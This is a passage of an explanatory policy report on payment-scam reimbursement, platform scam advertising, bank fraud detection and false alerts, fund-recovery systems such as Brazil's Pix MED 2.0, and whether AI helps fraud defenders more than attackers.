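Members of the old voluntary code repaid four times as large a share of losses as most other firms, yet average losses on transactions it covered were a little over a quarter as large. If generous refunds made people very careless, those losses should have been higher. But the members were mostly big banks with better defences and perhaps more cautious customers, so the comparison is only weak evidence against that effect.

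On this evidence, fear of moral hazard is a poor reason to leave victims without repayment. It is a better reason to keep the £100 deduction, which costs the woman in Leeds little but takes away most of the refund on a pair of fake trainers. Firms that belonged to the old code deducted something in 53% of cases and other firms in 93%, so comparing the two groups may show whether the deduction affects how careful customers are.

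### What the platforms earn, and how they answer

The best evidence of a platform's incentives comes from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In one document, Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud. It charged other suspicious advertisers higher prices to deter them, but this also brought in money.

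The documents also compared the fines Meta expected, up to $1 billion, with the $3.5 billion it was earning every six months from scam advertisements with a higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. The advertisements showing Bailey ran on X, which these figures don't cover, but any platform that sells advertising faces a similar conflict of interest.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective view that distorted the company's approach. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate advertisements. He also said that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements so far that year, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months. Meta says scams are bad for its business because neither users nor honest advertisers want them.

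The removals show that Meta is doing something, but they are hard to interpret. An advertisement that Meta removed after a million people had seen it counts the same as one it stopped before anyone did. The 134 million advertisements also cannot be compared with the 15 billion views, because the units are different. The fall in users' reports is more encouraging, unless people had stopped bothering to report.

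Technology companies also have serious objections to paying for scams. They point out that criminals hide from them, such as by showing reviewers a harmless page and users a different one. A bank can see the payment and stop it, while a platform usually can't tell whether anyone paid. A platform that had to cover every loss might turn away small, honest advertisers it couldn't be sure of. Many scams also move to encrypted messages, which the company can't read. In Brussels, trade groups argued that liability would conflict with an EU ban on requiring platforms to monitor everything their users post.

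These objections are strongest for private messages and ordinary posts, and much weaker for a paid advertisement that uses the governor of the Bank of England to sell an investment. The platform can ask such an advertiser for proof of identity without reading anybody's messages.

### Would sharing the bill change anything?

Those who want platforms to pay often start with the share of scams that begin online. *No Half Measures* (Barnett, 2025), a report for a cross-party group of British MPs and peers, puts it at 70%. The report proposes a levy on technology companies and suggests looking at whether they should share the cost of repaying victims. Tide, a financial firm for small businesses, supported the report, and firms like it would benefit if technology companies paid part of that cost.

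The 70% figure is a share of scam cases, not of the money lost. Frontier cites PSR figures showing that online platforms account for 69% of cases but only 30% of losses. Calls and texts account for 12% of cases and 31% of losses, so the average loss is about six times as large as in a scam that starts online. On these figures, telecoms firms bear at least as much responsibility as platforms, though Bailey directed his complaint at social media.

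British payment firms repaid victims £249.6 million in the year to March 2026. If online platforms had to cover the full 30% linked to fraud that begins on their services, together they would pay about £75 million a year. That would be a real help to small payment firms. But Meta alone has annual revenue of more than $160 billion, so its share would be negligible. A bill of that size is unlikely to change how a large platform checks its advertisers.

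The British communications regulator, Ofcom, has proposed rules on fraudulent advertising that would make platforms check that advertisers represent the companies they claim to, Venkataramakrishnan reports. A platform that broke the rules could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue. Such a fine wouldn't repay victims, but it could be much larger than a share of the refunds, which would give a large platform far more reason to act. Countries could reasonably have banks repay victims quickly and also have regulators fine platforms that sell advertisements without checking the buyers.

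The PSR has also said that technology and telecoms firms must play their part. It regulates payment systems, so it can't make platforms pay, but it can publish evidence about them. PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) says the regulator will report by the end of 2026 on the platforms and services that fraudsters used most in 2024 and 2025. It will also consult in December on collecting such data every year and plans to decide by May 2027. The data will depend partly on what victims remember, and a scam that began with an advertisement on one platform may have moved to another company's messaging app before the victim paid.

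## Can banks and payment systems stop AI-driven fraud?

Banks and payment systems already stop much fraud, but they are much better at stopping a thief who breaks into an account than a scammer who persuades a customer to send the money. AI makes their detection more accurate, but in the most detailed public test, combining banks' data with a payment system's produced only a modest gain. Any detection system also holds up honest people's money.

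### How the defences work

Kant argued in Bangkok that banks should scrutinize transactions as well as customers. An identity check does little to stop a student who opens an account honestly and then rents it to a gang.

A bank monitors transactions with a machine-learning model trained on its past payments, including those it later confirmed as fraud. The model learns which combinations of amount, time, device and recipient tend to go with fraud. When the woman in Leeds orders her £8,000 transfer, the model compares it with her usual payments and with those past frauds, and gives it a risk score in a fraction of a second. The bank decides in advance how to handle each score, so it might allow low-scoring payments, hold mid-range ones or show a warning, and block high-scoring ones.

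Some banks also check how the customer types, swipes and holds the phone. Chang and colleagues describe this as a move from asking whether the password is correct to asking whether the user is acting under pressure. A thief using someone else's account will often type differently from its owner, but a customer who happily believes she is investing may behave as usual. British banks can also ask phone companies whether a customer's number has recently moved to a new SIM card, which suggests that a thief is intercepting her passcodes.

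A name check compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. It can catch a fraudster who sends an invoice in a builder's name but gives the number of the fraudster's own account. It would not help the woman in Leeds if the adviser gave her the name on the mule account and a plausible reason for it.

Other defences give customers and banks more time to stop fraud. Malaysian banks impose a 12-hour wait when someone registers a new device or raises a transfer limit, so that the real owner can see the alert and suspend the account. British banks can hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Banks can also share lists of mule accounts, and if the money has already gone, they can ask the receiving bank to freeze and return it.

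| Defence | Against a thief in the account | Against a scam the customer pays herself |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scoring | Good, since the thief's payments look unusual | Works if the payment or the recipient looks unusual |
| Behavioural signals | Good | Weak if the victim is calm |
| Name check | Weak, since the thief ignores the warning | Catches fake invoices and some impersonation |
| Delay | Good, if the owner sees the alert | Works if the victim has time to doubt, or someone reaches her |
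| Shared lists of mule accounts | Good, once a bank has identified the account | The same |
| Recall of funds | Works only while the money is still there | The same, but victims often notice later |

Defences that mainly stop unauthorised fraud are still worth having, because this type of fraud made up 71% of the cases and losses at American financial institutions in research that PYMNTS carried out with the payments company Block.

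### Why most alerts are wrong

Fraud is so rare that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose customers make 1,000,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. (The British rate is of this order, with about 35,000 scam payments a month among more than 400 million instant transfers.) A detection system catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the good payments:

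100 × 90% = 90 true alerts

999,900 × 1% = 9,999 false alerts

90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%, or about 1 alert in 112

A false positive is a legitimate payment or customer that a fraud check wrongly flags. The table shows what happens if the bank reduces them while catching the same 90 frauds.

| Good payments wrongly flagged | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
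| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 1 in 2 |

If an employee needs ten minutes to check each alert, the alerts in the first row take about 1,680 hours of work and those in the second about 180. A bank can cut false alerts by flagging only the highest scores, but then it misses more fraud. To cut them without missing more fraud, it needs a better model or better data.

Alerts about scams are also harder to resolve than alerts about stolen cards. If a bank suspects that a thief has a customer's card, it can text her to ask whether she made the payment, and her answer usually settles the matter. Asking the woman in Leeds would not have exposed the scam, because she had made the payment herself and would have said so.

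Published "false positive rates" can mislead because the phrase has two meanings. The 1% in the example is the share of good payments wrongly flagged, but many people use the phrase for the share of alerts that are wrong, which is 99% in the first row. BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* cites reports that at many banks as many as 95% of alerts are wrong. GBG, a company that sells fraud detection, claims a false positive rate below 4% at the Malaysian bank AmBank, according to Chang and colleagues. If that is a share of alerts, the system is far more accurate than those banks' systems, but if it is a share of good payments, AmBank could be wrongly flagging nearly 40,000 of every million good payments.

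### What happens to the people who are blocked

A customer who makes 20 payments a month makes 240 a year. If her bank wrongly flags 1% of legitimate payments at random, there is a 91% chance that it will flag at least one of hers that year. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, the chance is 21%. Her chance of paying a fraudster in the same year is about 2%, so at either rate she is much more likely to have a legitimate payment flagged.

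The harm depends on what the bank does next. A warning on the screen delays the customer by a few seconds. A held payment can prevent a trader from buying her morning's stock, and a frozen account can leave a family unable to buy food.

Some customers are also more likely than others to trigger false alerts. A model compares a payment with the customer's past payments, and people new to banking have little history. Chang and colleagues warn that this increases the risk of exclusion among people whom banks have served poorly, and that face recognition may work less well for some groups than for others. Detection systems also look for accounts that receive money from many small accounts, as mule accounts do, so they can wrongly flag a busy street-food stall that accepts QR payments.

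Some countries now block accounts on a large scale. India's telecoms ministry gives banks a risk rating for each mobile number, and in the first three months the ratings led banks to freeze over a million accounts and wallets. If 5% of those freezes were mistakes, more than 50,000 accounts belonged to people who had done nothing wrong. Vietnam required face scans for all accounts, and by August 2025 this had removed nearly 86 million that the authorities described as dormant or fraudulent. They also reported that fraud and theft cases affecting individuals had fallen by 59%. But the 86 million includes accounts that people had merely stopped using, as well as those used by gangs, and perhaps some whose owners couldn't complete the scan.

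Brazil's central bank stores information on people whom banks have identified as fraudsters and shares it with every institution in Pix, the country's instant payment system, according to its *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2025). Since November 2024, a bank that confirms a customer's part in a Pix fraud has had to stop that customer from moving money through Pix. This makes it harder for money mules to move stolen funds, but a mistaken fraud record can follow an innocent person from bank to bank and shut them out of Brazil's most widely used means of payment.

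A trader whose bank has frozen her takings for a week has a stronger reason to go back to cash than one who has only heard about scams. Blocking too many honest customers could also undermine the fight against crime. RUSI cites a Financial Action Task Force warning that people who exclude themselves from the formal economy increase the risk of money laundering. It is hard to tell how often banks drive customers away, because authorities and vendors usually report the frauds they stopped but not the honest customers they blocked.

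Milder measures can limit the damage. Pix users can pay from a phone they haven't registered, up to 200 reais at a time and 1,000 reais a day. Someone who has lost a phone can therefore buy groceries with a new one, but the limits are too low to interest most thieves. In Malaysia, banks have agreed on procedures for handling mule accounts that are meant to leave victims with basic financial services, according to the industry paper that the BIS published.

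### What banks gain by sharing data

The payment system that connects banks has a record of every transfer between them, which no single bank has, but it has less information about the people making the transfers. In Project Hertha, the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England tested what banks and a payment system could find together.

They built an artificial payment system modelled on the UK's, with 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks and 308 million transactions over a year. They added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types, trained the models on seven of the types, and then tested them on finding accounts involved in any of the ten. The table shows the share of illicit accounts the models found.

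| Who was looking | Familiar schemes | New schemes | All schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks with the payment system's risk scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |

The BIS Innovation Hub correctly reports that the models found 12% more illicit accounts overall with the extra data, but that is a gain of only five percentage points. The models flagged 1% of accounts, about as many as were illicit, so the share of illicit accounts they found roughly equals the share of flags that were right. Even with the extra data, about half of the flagged accounts were innocent.

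The payment system was much more accurate when it flagged fewer accounts. When it flagged only the 500 riskiest, 5% of its flags were wrong. When it flagged the most accounts, it found 51% of the illicit ones, but 73% of its flags were wrong. A bank might reasonably freeze the accounts flagged in the first case, but in the second it should only investigate them further.

Sharing data helped most with complicated schemes that ran through many accounts at different banks, but did little for schemes that mixed bank transfers with cash. The models also depended heavily on confirmed past cases. A payment system that learned from them found 39% of illicit accounts, while one that only looked for unusual behaviour found 6%. This is a problem where victims seldom report fraud, because banks then have few confirmed cases to learn from.

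Hertha was a simulation, and experts designed its criminal schemes. Real gangs may be harder to catch, and real banks never find out about much of the crime that passes through them. Hertha also tested whether models could find laundering networks, which is different from recognising when a victim is about to pay.

A British pilot came closer to that. Pay.UK, which runs the country's instant transfers, had Visa and two other technology companies score billions of past payments from a 12-month period. According to the industry paper from the BIS, detection improved by 40% on average, with five false alerts for each true one. At that ratio, in the example of a million payments, a system that caught 90 frauds would wrongly flag 450 good payments, or 0.045%. That would be very good, but the payments were old, so nobody had to decide whether to stop a real customer or persuade her that she was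 dealing with a criminal.

Visa also reports that it identified 54% of the frauds that banks' own systems had missed, and that it could prevent £330 million a year in losses to authorised fraud. The official evaluation of the UK's reimbursement rule implies that such losses over Faster Payments were about £350 million in 2023, and 54% of that is only about £190 million. Visa may have started from a broader total, but its estimate still seems too high, since identifying a fraud doesn't always prevent the loss.

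Other figures from live systems come from the organisations that run them. Iberpay, which combines payment data from more than 70 banks in Spain, reports that 52% of its alerts were for frauds the banks hadn't known about. That is far better than one in 12, perhaps because a mule account that has taken many payments leaves more evidence than a single transfer does. EBA Clearing, which processes euro payments, reports a 35% fall in fraud among banks that adopted its system early. The industry paper gives this figure as "up to" 35%, so the figure probably describes the most successful banks rather than the average.

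### Do warnings and delays work?

The Dutch bank Rabobank introduced a name check in 2017 and reported that invoice fraud fell by 70% within nine months, while payments sent to the wrong account by mistake fell by half. In the UK, claims over misdirected payments fell by 53% after banks adopted name checks, and the company that supplies the check to Lloyds says the bank's transfer scams fell by 30%. These are before-and-after comparisons, and the industry paper says fraudsters moved to British firms that didn't yet have the check, so scams at Lloyds could have fallen without a fall across the country.

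The check works best against mistakes and fake invoices, since it can only tell the customer that a name is wrong. The paper acknowledges that it won't reveal a problem if the payer is already convinced that the recipient is honest. The check also raises false alarms over nicknames, joint accounts and businesses with several trading names. Chang and colleagues warn that customers who see too many false alarms may learn to click past them.

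Malaysia's central bank reported that unauthorised fraud involving malware and phishing fell by 52% in 2024. It had combined the 12-hour wait with a limit of one device per customer and a "kill switch" for suspending the account, so the figure can't show how much the wait contributed. It also doesn't cover scams in which customers make the payment themselves.

For those, a delay should work better against some stories than others. A caller who imitates a crying son needs the money before the mother can reach her real son, so even an hour's delay could stop him. The woman in Leeds had believed her adviser for two weeks and could easily have believed him for another 72 hours. A delay would have helped her only if the bank had used the time to challenge her story, perhaps by showing her that other customers had lost money to the same account.

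Singapore's banks offer a stronger kind of delay, called Money Lock. A customer sets aside part of her savings, and nobody, including her, can move that money online. To unlock it, she has to go to a branch or a cash machine, which gives her time away from the scammer's messages. By mid-2025, 370,000 people had locked up more than S$30 billion, an average of about S$81,000 each. These figures don't measure how much fraud was prevented, and Money Lock doesn't help a street trader who needs all her money every day.

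### Can victims get their money back?

Since 2021, fraud victims who paid through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, have been able to ask their bank to recover the money from the account that received it. On average, this recovered only 9.3% of the disputed amount in 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025). Banks could freeze money only in the first account it reached, and gangs had usually already moved it elsewhere.

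A new version, MED 2.0, follows the money further. The victim's bank opens a case, and a central system traces payments out of the first account and the accounts after it. An algorithm picks the most likely routes and notifies the banks along them. Those banks freeze what they can and have up to seven days to accept or reject the claim. The system then requests the money from one account after another until the victim has been repaid or the accounts are empty.

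In the central bank's example, a victim loses $1,000. The system finds nothing in the first account, recovers $200 from the second, finds nothing in the third and recovers $50 from the fourth. The fifth still holds $800, from which the system takes the remaining $750. Under the old rules, the victim would have received nothing. In real cases, victims will often recover less than in this example, because a gang that knows about the tracing can withdraw cash or buy cryptocurrency sooner.

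Since October 2025, Brazil has also required banks' apps to include a button for disputing fraudulent Pix payments. The Paypers' *Pix introduces digital dispute feature for fraud cases* reports that successful claimants should get their money back within eleven days of filing. MED 2.0 has been running since 11 May 2026, according to Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026). Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026), a March presentation, had still listed it as work in progress.

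Brazil can use the 9.3% as a baseline for judging the new system. But if the button encourages more people to dispute payments they have little hope of recovering, the percentage could fall even as victims get more money back in total.

Criminals have also used the recovery system to defraud honest merchants. A buyer can pay a shop, take the goods, and then claim that the payment was fraudulent. Or he can pretend to have paid by mistake, persuade the shopkeeper to send the money back, and then recover the original payment as well. Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix* (2026) describes a fraud of this kind in which merchants lost their money twice. In September 2026 the central bank extended the time to contest such refunds from 30 days to 80. Portal iG's *Nova regra do Pix amplia prazo para contestar golpe* (2026) reports that the longer period covers anyone who received a Pix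 payment legitimately and lost it to a false claim. The extension helps, but a small shop may struggle to wait weeks for its money.

Elsewhere, authorities have frozen much more money than they have returned. Indonesia's anti-scam centre has secured 511 billion rupiah and returned 161 billion to victims, a little under a third. Malaysia's centre had recovered 12.9 million ringgit by the third quarter of 2025 and returned 2 million. The rest may still reach victims, but investigators first have to work out whose money it is, which is difficult when a mule account holds money from several of them.

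### Fast payments across borders

An older bank transfer might take a day or more to arrive, which gave the bank time to check it. An instant payment arrives in seconds, and the sender usually can't cancel it. Bailey said in Bangkok that faster payments are of no use if they are unsafe. That is overstated for domestic systems, which vegetable sellers clearly find useful despite the fraud, but it is a good argument for delaying the few payments that look dangerous. If a bank delays only large transfers to new recipients, nearly all payments can stay instant.

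The argument is stronger for cross-border payments, where speed has improved more than protection. In Europe, 71% of card payment fraud in 2023 involved cross-border payments. The BIS paper recommends tackling fraud in instant cross-border transfers now, while there are still few such transfers. Name checks mostly work within one country or region, and only a few countries, including Brazil and the UK, have clear laws that let a bank pause a suspicious payment.

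Privacy law may also stop a bank in Leeds from telling a foreign bank why it suspects a customer. Money-laundering rules can further restrict whom banks tell about a suspicious payment, because they forbid tipping off the suspect. Project Hertha suggests a partial solution. Its payment system used only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the two accounts. But Hertha covered a single country, and codes from one country can't be used in another unless both have agreed on how to match them.

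Police can sometimes act faster than banks' legal departments. Under Project FRONTIER+, anti-scam centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong, Thailand and three other places contact each other directly. In an operation in May and June 2025, Singapore and six partners froze 32,600 accounts and recovered S$26.2 million. That averages about S$800 per account, so most were probably nearly empty when frozen.

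Many poorer countries would struggle to run such operations. Chang and colleagues note that detection platforms are expensive and need data scientists, and that checks against a national identity database fail when the database is offline. Free software could reduce some of the cost. Tazama, an open-source project, lets a payment system monitor transactions as they happen, but somebody still has to investigate its alerts. RUSI points out that an unprecedented fall in foreign aid has also reduced the money available for fighting fraud.

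### Does AI help defenders as much as attackers?

So far, AI has probably helped scammers more while they are talking to the victim, and banks more once the money starts to move. A language model can make the adviser in Leeds more charming, but it can't hide that twelve strangers have paid into the same account and the money left within minutes. Newer AI models are also better at recognising unfamiliar schemes. Hertha scored each model on both how many illicit accounts it found and how often its flags were right. On new types of scheme, a more advanced model raised the payment system's score from 0.10 to 0.23. That is still low, but the improvement matters because criminals change their methods when the old ones stop working.

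But banks can't adopt new models as freely as gangs, which need no permission and lose almost nothing when a message fails. A bank needs confirmed fraud cases to train on and the legal right to use other firms' data, and each false alert takes up staff time and may drive away a customer. According to PYMNTS, the IMF expects AI to improve detection greatly, but only as far as the quality and breadth of the available data allow.

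Banks also have to catch a larger share of frauds as attempts increase, or more will succeed. If AI doubled the number of frauds in the example from 100 to 200 per million payments, a system that caught 90% would miss 20 instead of 10. To keep the number at 10, it would have to catch 95% without blocking more legitimate customers.
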